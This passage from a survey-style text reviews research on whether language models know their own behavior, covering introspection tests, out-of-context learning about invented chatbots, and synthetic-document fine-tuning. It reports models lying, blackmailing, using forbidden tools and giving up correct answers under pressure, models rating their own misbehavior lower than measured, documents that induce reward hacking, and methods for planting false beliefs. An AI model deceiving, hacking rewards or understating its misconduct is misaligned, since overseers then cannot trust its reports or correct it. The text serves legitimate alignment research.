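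## Whether a model's account of its behavior is about that model

A user might ask an ordinary chatbot, one not deliberately trained to have a particular habit, whether it gives in when people contradict it. The chatbot may answer correctly because it has information about itself, or because it has learned how chatbots behave and most behave alike. To tell these explanations apart, researchers test whether a model predicts its own behavior better than other models can.

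### Predicting a single reply

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind. They recorded how a model continued phrases such as "Near the summits of Mount", then fine-tuned it to answer questions about its own continuations. For example, they asked it for the second character of its continuation. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct answer was "u".

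After training on 30,000 such examples, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own responses to new kinds of prompts 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's responses correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability doesn't explain why Llama did better. GPT-4o also predicted its own responses better than Llama predicted them (49.4% against 36.6%).

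The researchers then changed the GPT-4o model's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not train it on any questions about its new behavior. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues concluded that the models could introspect, meaning they had access to facts about themselves that could not be derived from their training data. But the question includes the original prompt, as in the experiment by Naphade and colleagues, so Llama can apply the preferences that would produce its reply, while GPT-4o has to learn them from examples. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes the related objection that a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two differ, without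 any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also cites an argument that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself.

The advantage also disappeared on some questions. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer if a user said "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

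Later experiments have found only in some cases that a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their answers. A Qwen model trained this way predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each showed some advantage in predicting themselves. Without such training, even strong models miss simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a math problem whose answer was 623. With a misleading sentence added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten, though both had predicted that the sentence would not change their answer.

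### Predicting habits

A user who asks whether a chatbot gives in under pressure wants to know about its habits over many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar studied habits in nine evaluations. The evaluations measured how often models did the following:

- favored some demographic groups in decisions about loans or parole
- answered exam questions correctly
- abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed
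- chose a wrong answer because it earned more points
- used a forbidden tool under pressure
- broke an airline's rules while serving a customer
- passed the airline customer to a human agent
- lied under pressure
- took harmful actions, such as blackmail, in scenarios that threatened their goals

The researchers tested six small and mid-sized models and three larger ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the larger models both with and without extra reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

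They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured a rate for each. In the test of abandoned answers, the conditions were the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If a model answered a law question correctly, a user insisted on another option. The model's rate for law was the share of correct answers it gave up. The researchers separately asked the model to predict that rate.

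The score is the correlation between a model's predictions and its measured rates of misbehavior, so it shows whether the model can predict on which subjects it misbehaves more. Like gamma for judgments of learning, it ignores whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. A model that predicts 0% for every subject scores zero.

The table shows the scores, averaged over models and evaluations.

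| Who makes the prediction | Information provided | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
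| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Nobody; the average measured rate of other models | None | 0.53 |

Without further information, the models' accounts of themselves were almost useless for predicting their behavior. Giving the models the exact questions helped, but they predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference between the two results, 0.24 and 0.28, is within the margin of error.

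### What each control rules out

The question about "capable AI agents in general" tests whether the model is using information about itself. A model that sees the exact questions might answer both versions by working out how it would respond, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to avoid the word "you" before the final question. Six models then scored 0.37 when asked about themselves and 0.38 when asked about AI agents. When the models received only a description, they scored higher on the generic question under the original instructions, but that advantage disappeared under the rewritten ones, where they scored below 0.10 on both questions.

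To test whether a model's predictions about itself contain information specific to that model, they can be compared with other models' predictions. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average of other models' predictions of their own rates fit a target model better than the target's own predictions did. Averaging gives an unfair advantage because the errors of individual models partly cancel, so they also compared the models one at a time. A model's predictions correlated only slightly better with its own behavior (0.27) than with that of other models (0.25). In earlier tuning data, this advantage had seemed to be concentrated in two evaluations, but it did not reappear there in the final test.

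Comparing the models with an outside analyst tests whether a model makes special use of its own record. Claude Sonnet 4, the analyst, predicted the measured rates better than the models did from the same records, but it may be better at reading data. So each of the six smaller models also read the other five models' records. Their predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.24 when they read their own record and 0.25 when they read another model's. A chatbot with access to its test results could describe itself more accurately, but anyone else who read those results could do the same.

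Other models' measured behavior shows how much of a model's behavior is typical. The researchers used it to estimate the share of the variation that is specific to one model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56.

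The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. A model has almost nothing specific to know about itself on that test, so its failure to show self-knowledge means little. The share was about 0.76 in the test of demographic bias, where the models could see everything they needed to make a prediction. They scored 0.26 whether the researchers asked about the model itself or about AI agents in general, which is better evidence that asking models about themselves added nothing.

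The airline evaluations also had high model-specific shares, and the models did better on them when asked about themselves. The correlations were 0.11 against −0.09 for breaking the rules, and 0.22 against 0.02 for passing the customer to a human. But each correlation is based on only seven conditions per model, and the models had to predict a long exchange from its opening. These results are too weak to show self-knowledge, though they are a reason not to rule it out.

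With the exact questions, a model's predictions about itself also contained a little information that the other models' measured behavior did not. A correlation of 0.12 remained after the researchers removed what that behavior could predict. This could reflect self-knowledge or only a good reading of the questions.

### "Zero percent" as an answer

Blandfort and Pawar use Llama 3.3 as an example. When asked in how many of 100 such conversations it would give up a correct answer, it answered none, whatever the subject. It gave the same answer when asked about a capable AI assistant instead of itself. A student who planned to revise with the model might conclude that they could safely check its answers in any subject by arguing with it.

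The student would be wrong to rely on the model's answer, because the model's rate of giving in varied between subjects and the answer didn't show where it was higher. On average, models in this evaluation predicted rates 8 percentage points below their measured ones. Some rated themselves most resistant in the subjects where they gave in most. The student would learn more from how often other models gave in, since their average correlated at 0.37 with Llama's rates. Llama's own predictions correlated at only 0.20, even when it had the exact test questions.

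In six of the nine evaluations, a high rate meant harmful behavior. In those six, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower on average when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The gap fell to 9 points when the models had the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves. They therefore seem to judge themselves more favorably, rather than simply predict lower rates for themselves.

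The researchers added this comparison after they saw the final test results, so it is less secure than the claims they fixed in advance. Asking about AI agents in general also doesn't remove the whole problem. In the evaluation of forbidden tools, the models' answers about themselves were 42 points below their measured rates, and their answers about AI agents were 35 points below. Every model in that evaluation denied, in every condition, that it would ever use such a tool.

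The models' answers suggest one reason for the difference. When asked about "you", models often stated a policy, such as that they would not do it, and gave a rate of exactly zero. When asked about AI assistants, they more often estimated how many would do it. This may also happen with people. Zeng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people's predictions of their own behavior are systematically biased.

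The models might also know their real rates and hide them. To test this, the researchers borrowed a method from surveys on sensitive topics. They asked a model how many actions on a list it would take, without asking which ones, then asked again with the sensitive action removed from the list. The difference between the two answers estimates how often the model would take that action, without requiring it to admit to it. The estimates didn't correlate with behavior in any of the four evaluations where the researchers tried this. More casual wording helped only one model in one evaluation. These checks make deliberate concealment a less likely explanation, though the researchers say they can't fully distinguish it from ignorance.

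More capable models did not clearly know themselves better. In the four evaluations suitable for comparison, larger models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than smaller models', with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Where larger models did predict their own behavior better, they also predicted other models' behavior better, by about the same amount.

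### Training a model on its own record

If a model lacks information about its habits, a developer could measure them and fine-tune the model on the results. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 83 of 100 questions of a certain kind, and the developer trains it to say "83" when asked how often it would answer yes. This training changes the weights, which also determine how often the model answers yes. If the rate falls to 70, the model will still say "83", which was its rate before the training.

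Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They measured each model's tendency to say yes by asking about the same behavior in two ways, one where "yes" endorses it and one where "no" does. If a model endorses the behavior 60% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second, the gap is 15 points. They trained the models to report their rates of answering yes, then tested the models' predictions of the gap on kinds of question not used in training. They also measured each model's behavior again after training.

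| Model | Correlation with own behavior before training | Correlation with new behavior after training | Correlation with old behavior after training | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behavior. The researchers say that Llama, whose behavior changed most, was partly describing its old behavior. That description fits Qwen better, because Qwen's predictions matched its old behavior more closely than its new behavior. Llama's predictions matched its new behavior more closely, although its training included only the old rates. Gemma's and DeepSeek's behavior changed so little that their predictions matched the old and new behavior nearly equally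 well.

A developer can't know in advance how much training will change the behavior, so they have to measure it again afterward. If the behavior has changed, they could train on the new measurements and repeat the process until the model's reports match its behavior.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look more self-aware by making it more typical. After the models were trained on their own rates, their self-reports improved in the test of demographic bias. But for three of the four models, the average of other models' rates also predicted the model's behavior better. The correlation with Gemma's behavior rose by 0.41 for its self-reports and by 0.12 for the other models' average, so only the remaining 0.29 can count as a gain in information about Gemma itself. The gains did not carry over consistently to the other evaluations.

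The researchers also repeated the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used. Llama 3.3 improved from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting features of its next reply, but the average correlation for its self-reports about habits barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Training a model to predict one reply evidently doesn't teach it how it behaves across many conversations.

Binder and colleagues had already noticed that fine-tuning slightly shifted the models' behavior, so they trained the outside model on the behavior of the fine-tuned Llama, not the original. Zeng and colleagues found that the shift made little difference in their experiments. They took the correct answers from each model before training, and recalculating those answers during training did not significantly change the results. They attribute this to their training changing the weights only slightly, so how much the shift matters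 probably depends on the method and the behavior.

### Large trained changes and ordinary differences

These results seem to conflict with the studies in which fine-tuned models described their new habits. For example, in the experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues, models rated themselves as more misaligned after harmful fine-tuning and less so after retraining. But that experiment compared versions of the same model before and after training that changed its behavior a great deal. Blandfort and Pawar instead tested whether a model could predict ordinary differences between conditions, such as giving in more often on law than on physics. A model could correctly report that it had become harmful without knowing in which situations it was most harmful.

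The two kinds of study also used different controls. Vaugrante and colleagues did not ask their models about AI systems in general, so they can't rule out a general shift. The newer study used ordinary models, which had not undergone such a shift.

Research on tools that read a model's activations suggests that habits trained into a model on purpose are easier to detect than ordinary ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected behaviors that nobody had deliberately trained. In one, Gemma 3 misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because two variables were named "max" and "min". With the variables renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The researchers then gave another model three tools that had helped investigators find deliberately trained habits, but none improved its predictions of whether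 such edits would change the behavior. The study didn't test self-reports, but it suggests that methods which work on trained habits may not work on ordinary ones.

In these nine evaluations, the models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general, and fit other models almost as well. The size of the change and the kind of comparison could plausibly explain the more positive results elsewhere, but no study has varied both in the same models. Blandfort and Pawar also suggest, without testing it, that models learned their general picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants.

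Blandfort and Pawar offer another conjecture about why training helps a model answer questions about single replies but not about its habits. A model computes its next reply while processing the prompt, so training may only have to connect that computation to a question about it. How often the model does something across many conversations need not be represented in its activations for a single prompt, so it might have to learn that rate as a separate fact. Researchers could test this by training linear probes to predict a model's rates from its activations, but the paper leaves that for future work.

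## Invented chatbots described in training documents

A model can also learn what a chatbot does from text that describes the chatbot, without any examples of its behavior. To test whether a model can then behave as described, researchers fine-tune it on documents about invented chatbots, which it can't have learned about in pretraining.

### From a description to a behavior

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. Pangolin, for example, answers every question in German. The fine-tuning documents described the tasks but never showed any of the seven chatbots doing its task. The researchers then named a chatbot in a prompt and asked the model how that chatbot would answer a question, such as what the weather was like that day. The model got the Pangolin question right if its answer was in German.

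The prompt didn't mention German, so the model had to recall the description from its weights and act on it. This is out-of-context reasoning. The models in the experiments by Betley and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction, from examples to a description.

The researchers first trained the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot. The model was right at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference they attribute to noise in the scoring. They then had ChatGPT rephrase each sentence in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and trained on those instead, which raised the score to 17%.

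They didn't establish why paraphrases help. A model may learn 300 identical copies as one fixed string, whereas 300 different sentences have little in common except the fact. This would fit Zucchet and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and memorization. Web pages also tend to repeat a fact in different words, so the paraphrases are closer than the copies to real pretraining data.

The score rose again, to about 37%, when the researchers added three more chatbots with both descriptions and examples. These examples didn't show any of the tested tasks, but they could teach the model that a description predicts what a chatbot does. Without paraphrases, the examples didn't help at all. The average hides large differences between tasks:

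| Chatbot | Described task | Correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's international calling code | 60% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% |
| Narwhal | Identify the sentiment of a text | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% |
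| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |

So Pangolin, the paper's main example, failed in this version of the test. It did better in a harder version, which required the model to combine information from two sets of documents. One set linked Pangolin to an invented company, Latent AI, without mentioning German. The other described Pangolin as answering in German, without mentioning Latent. The prompt then asked for a reply from Latent's AI assistant without naming Pangolin.

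The best model in this version, a Llama model with 13 billion weights, averaged only 9% across the seven tasks. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the Pangolin questions in German. A model is unlikely to answer an English question in German by chance, so this is good evidence that the models combined the two facts, though only for one task and one wording.

Larger models did better. In the one-document version, the four GPT-3 models scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest. Even the smallest could learn to recall the descriptions when asked in new words, so size mattered mostly for acting on the descriptions. Some of the gain comes from better general ability, since smaller models also did worse on the tasks when the description was in the prompt.

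### A description can guide later training

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether descriptions affect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on all the chatbot documents and another on the same documents without those about Pangolin. Then they trained both copies to write film reviews, with a prompt in English and this reward:

reward = sentiment score (0 to 1) + 10 × (1 if the review is in German, otherwise 0)

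The copy without the Pangolin documents learned to write more positive reviews and stopped improving at a reward of about 0.95. The other copy was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 updates, and its reward reached about 9.2. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that a model sometimes gives. The Pangolin documents presumably made German reviews just likely enough to occur, and the large reward then reinforced them. After this training, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a chatbot other than Pangolin.

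The film-review task gave the model no examples of the correct behavior that could conflict with the documents. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested such a conflict. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on conversations in which the assistant gave advice about broken objects, such as a chair, but refused to give advice about injured or infected body parts. For a few body parts that didn't appear in these conversations, they added statements, in 200 phrasings, that the assistant should give advice. For some of the remaining objects, they added statements that it should refuse.

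They measured how far the statements moved the model from refusing toward advising, compared with a model trained on the conversations alone:

effect = log(p(advice) / p(refusal)), with statements − log(p(advice) / p(refusal)), without statements

The researchers reversed the sign for items where the statements called for refusal, so a positive effect always means the model moved in the direction of the statements. The average effect over 20 training runs was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). A shift of that size would raise a 1% chance of giving advice to about 1.8%, though the researchers describe the change as one from 1% to 3%. The statements changed the model's behavior, but it still refused almost every time.

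To test the effect of model size, the researchers trained GPT-3 models to write profiles of teachers. In the training examples, most of the European teachers were men and most of the African teachers were women. The training data also included statements about particular countries, for example that hardly any teachers in a certain country are men. The statements again had a small, consistent effect, which was only surprisingly slightly larger in a model with 175 billion weights than in one with 330 million. Further tests ruled out simple word matching between the prompt and the statements as the cause.

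So when training contains many examples of one behavior and some text describing another, these older models, at least, mostly follow the examples. Descriptions may matter more when they come first and the examples don't contradict them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they had trained on beforehand.

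### Working out a name from replies

In the Pangolin experiments, the prompt told the model which chatbot to answer as. Berglund and colleagues distinguish a model knowing facts about a chatbot from knowing that it is that chatbot. They give the example of Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs medication every day. He won't take any until he realizes he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model that has learned about Pangolin may have no reason to apply the description to itself. Until something links the name to the model, the description is knowledge about someone else, like the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues taught GPT-4o to state for "Macbeth".

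Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could make that link from its own replies. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data included no replies from the chatbots.

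The researchers then opened a conversation in which the assistant appeared to have already answered several questions in the style of one of the chatbots. These replies came from a language model instructed to behave that way, and they were in the tested model's context window, not its training data. The researchers then asked variations of "What is your name and how do you behave?"

After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It gave the next most common name, Axolotl, less than 1% of the time. But it had already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when the conversation contained no earlier replies. The descriptions alone had led it to adopt the name about half the time, and the replies did the rest. The standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence gives a measure of their contribution:

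odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence

The German replies raised the odds from 0.96 (0.49/0.51) to at least 5.25 (0.84/0.16), a factor of about 5.5 or more. This increase is substantial, but the evidence warranted a larger one because Pangolin was the only one of the three chatbots that answers in German.

GPT-4o rarely identified Albatross or Axolotl from their replies, and it called itself Axolotl less often after a series of vowel-heavy replies than before. It was better at describing a chatbot's behavior than at naming the chatbot. GPT-4o mini didn't show the effect for any of the chatbots. The researchers suggest that model size explains the difference between the two models, and that the names Albatross and Axolotl may be harder to produce because they take more tokens. They note that token length wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behavior more often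 than the others'.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on replies in Axolotl's style instead of showing it replies in a conversation. The training had seven rounds, and the share of words in the training replies that began with vowels rose from 30–40% in the first round to more than 90% in the last. The model that had already trained on the descriptions learned the style faster, reaching after four rounds the level that an ordinary GPT-4o reached after seven. It also began to call itself Axolotl more often, without any replies in the conversation. This peaked after the second round and then declined, even as the model's style became more like Axolotl's, and by the sixth round it used the name less often than before the first. The researchers mention that later training may have made the model forget the descriptions, but they leave open whether the decline counts against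 abduction.

Of these experiments, the German result comes closest to a model working out its identity from its own behavior. A risk-seeking model may need only a push toward a concept to describe itself, but such a push can't explain this result. Answering in German doesn't make the word "Pangolin" more likely unless the model has also learned which chatbot answers in German. To name Pangolin, the model needed both the description in its weights and the German replies in the conversation.

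How the model combined them is less clear. Imran and colleagues propose two possibilities. In one, the model infers a description from the replies ("this assistant answers in German") and then recalls the name that goes with it. In the other, training has placed the name and the description close together in the model's activations, so German replies bring up the name by association. They suggest that only the first would let a model answer questions such as "Which chatbot would not have written these replies?" Another test could put the German text in the user's messages and leave the assistant's in English. If the model still called itself Pangolin, its answer would depend on German being present, not on who wrote it.

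The model's conclusion was false because the model was GPT-4o, Pangolin doesn't exist, and another model had written the replies. Even sound reasoning from those replies could mislead the model about itself.

### Planting a claim with synthetic documents

Developers and researchers can also describe a model in whole documents instead of single sentences. In April 2025, Anthropic published a method for this called synthetic-document fine-tuning. A language model writes several paragraphs about a world in which a chosen claim is true, then generates many documents that take the claim for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The model under study trains on these documents by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. Researchers have used the method to train models on false claims about baking, physics and the models' own situation.

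In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold such claims. They planted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in the version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, each starting with a short tag, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tags and web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim when it was irrelevant.

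One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking the model about baking temperatures, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget, all of which depend on the temperature. Models trained on the documents usually applied the claim, except when it contradicted basic knowledge, and so did models that had only received it in a persuasive prompt.

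When the researchers told the models, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to answer from common sense, the prompted models largely gave up the claim, but the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it. The fine-tuned models also kept it through four rounds of debate with another language model, and often tried to convince their opponent. Asking a Qwen model to reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently weaken the claims either.

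The first of these tests bears directly on what a model can know about its training. The model had been fine-tuned on the false claim shortly before, but it generally couldn't use the true warning to find the claim, a failure resembling source amnesia.

Models were less consistent in accepting claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it.

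The researchers also used probes to test whether planted claims looked like genuine knowledge in the model's activations. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects on which they had planted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on all but one subject, then tested it on the one left out. They included the true planted claims to keep the probe from simply detecting synthetic text or the recency signal that Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found. The table shows whether the probe could identify each kind of false claim.

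| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the probe identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No, in every case |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually |
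| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Usually |

Even when the probe identifies a claim, the model may still believe it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have relied on traces of this. A model's behavior isn't conclusive evidence of belief either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model believes a planted claim, since it may be playing a role or may answer differently in another context.

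### Losing the source of a claim in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the effect of synthetic documents without fine-tuning a new model for each claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false claims. Before each document, they put its claim in a tag in the system prompt, which usually holds the developer's instructions. At test time, they put a new claim in the tag and asked a related question. For example, they claimed that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked how high above sea level Canada's capital is.

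A response counted as a success if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. "Belief" here means only that the model behaves as if the claim were true. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. Training on documents about 100 claims raised this to 65%, and training on documents about 10,000 claims raised it to 86%. When challenged, the model held these claims less firmly than models with ordinary synthetic-document training did.

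The model scores higher for failing to track the source of a claim that is still in its context window. When the original model went along with a claim, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. After training, the model often presented the claim as something it already knew, and sometimes invented authorities to support it.

To check whether the trained model still represented the claims as false without saying so, the researchers translated its intermediate activations into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false claim in the tag, but in the trained model they appeared about as rarely for false claims as for true ones. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning that penalized any mention of the tag. This raised scores on some tests, but they caution that it may only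 have taught the model to stop mentioning the source.

As a side effect, ordinary synthetic-document training made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as an "Ondari River" that appears nowhere outside the experiment. The model trained with tags kept most of this ability.

For claims about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested, Sutradhar and Roger measured only whether behavior changed, and they explicitly don't claim that the model believed what it was told. The model might act on such a claim because it accepts it or is just going along with it. In their first experiments, the tag had no clear advantage over ordinary instructions in the prompt.

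### True and false descriptions of the same model

Suppose two companies fine-tune identical copies of a model on the same documents, which say that staff read all of the model's conversations. Only one company's staff actually do. If both companies use the same program and random settings, the two models will have the same activations and give the same answer, with the same confidence, when a user asks whether anyone reads their conversations. That answer will be true for only one of the models, and nothing inside either model can reveal which one.

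Other false descriptions could conflict with something the model has learned. False claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the easiest to identify with the probes. The hardest were claims about events after the training cutoff, because the model had no competing information. Many claims about a model's own training probably resemble the second kind, because the model has no record of its training to check them against. Similarly, someone whose parents had always told them the wrong date of birth would be as sure of it as other people are of theirs.

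A model's behavior can contradict a description of it, but training on the description can also change the behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments with documents that discuss a tendency in Claude, Anthropic's model, to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers are graded. The documents contained no demonstrations of this, but training on them could make a model do it more or less often. A false description of a model's habit may therefore become true, and the model would then be correct when it repeats the description.

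A model can also learn how far to rely on a source. In another of their 2023 experiments, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news outlets. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a named source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. They then tested the model on the tasks of the other 20. When the unsourced descriptions had always agreed with one outlet, the model repeated that outlet's description 98% of the time. When they had agreed with it 75% of the time, the model repeated its description 92% of the time.

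This gives a model some protection against sources that are often wrong, but little against a developer whose documents are mostly accurate, because the true descriptions would make the model more likely to believe a false one from the same developer.

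## Text about AI systems and documents written for one model

A language model's pretraining data contain a lot of text about AI systems, including news reports, research papers, science fiction and copied conversations with chatbots. Almost none of it describes the model being trained, because that model didn't exist when the text was written. The text may still affect how the model behaves when a prompt describes it as an AI. Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch with more or less of such text.

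### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, along with unfriendly depictions of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. The blocklist removed about 9% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents.

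The third and fourth models trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set, an AI in a high-stakes situation behaves in a misaligned way, meaning it deceives people, seeks power or otherwise acts against its developers' wishes. In the other set, an AI faces the same kind of choice and behaves well, and the documents often explain why it rejected the alternative.

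To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. In one question, the model was designing its successor and could either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Each prompt began with a statement that the model was an AI, and the researchers asked every question with the two options in both orders. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

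They also made versions that trained on the documents only in a short stage at the end of pretraining, with about a tenth as much of this text. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered questions, before fine-tuning | Other questions, before fine-tuning | Covered questions, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
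| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned-AI documents added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Before fine-tuning, the model trained on little text about AI chose the misaligned option less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to questions the documents didn't cover. Documents about misaligned AI had a small effect when spread through pretraining and a large one when added at the end.

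None of this text was about the models. They applied what they had learned about AI systems in general to a situation in which the prompt called them an AI. Blandfort and Pawar had suggested, without testing it, that models get their general picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants, and this experiment supports that suggestion. But the experiment measured which of two described actions a model would pick, and the models were not asked to describe or predict their own behavior.

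### How much survived fine-tuning

The researchers then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. This shrank the gap in misaligned choices between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained with documents about aligned AI throughout, from 36 percentage points to 22. When the models were also told they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants, the first chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the second 9%.

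Fine-tuning made the model with aligned-AI documents slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in the fine-tuning data, which were mostly about users asking for toxic or dangerous content, and the synthetic documents, which were about deception and power-seeking by the AI.

The model that trained on misaligned-AI documents throughout pretraining ended with a score of 27%, lower than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that earlier exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove with fine-tuning. But they have no clear explanation for why this model's score had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, while the share of misaligned-AI documents in its data stayed the same. A model that trained on such documents only at the end of pretraining was still worse than the ordinary one after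 fine-tuning. So the effect of text about AI depends on when a model trains on it as well as on what it describes.

The experiment was also limited by its small models, its two-option questions, and fine-tuning that did not include reinforcement learning. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so the researchers trained each model only once and can't tell how much the results would vary by chance. The Allen Institute's own fine-tuned Olmo 3 model of similar size, released before these documents existed, chose the misaligned option 15% of the time, about as rarely as the models trained on aligned-AI documents. More thorough fine-tuning might achieve much of the same effect.

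The documents also resembled the test questions. In a variation, the researchers instead used stories about kind and trustworthy AI systems, mostly set outside high-stakes situations. Some stories used a reserved marker in place of the AI's name, and the prompt later told the model that it was that AI. Both kinds of story worked less well than the documents built around the test questions. The researchers think this may be mainly because those documents were similar to the questions, though many of the stories' tokens also went to plot and setting.

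### How a model might infer what it is

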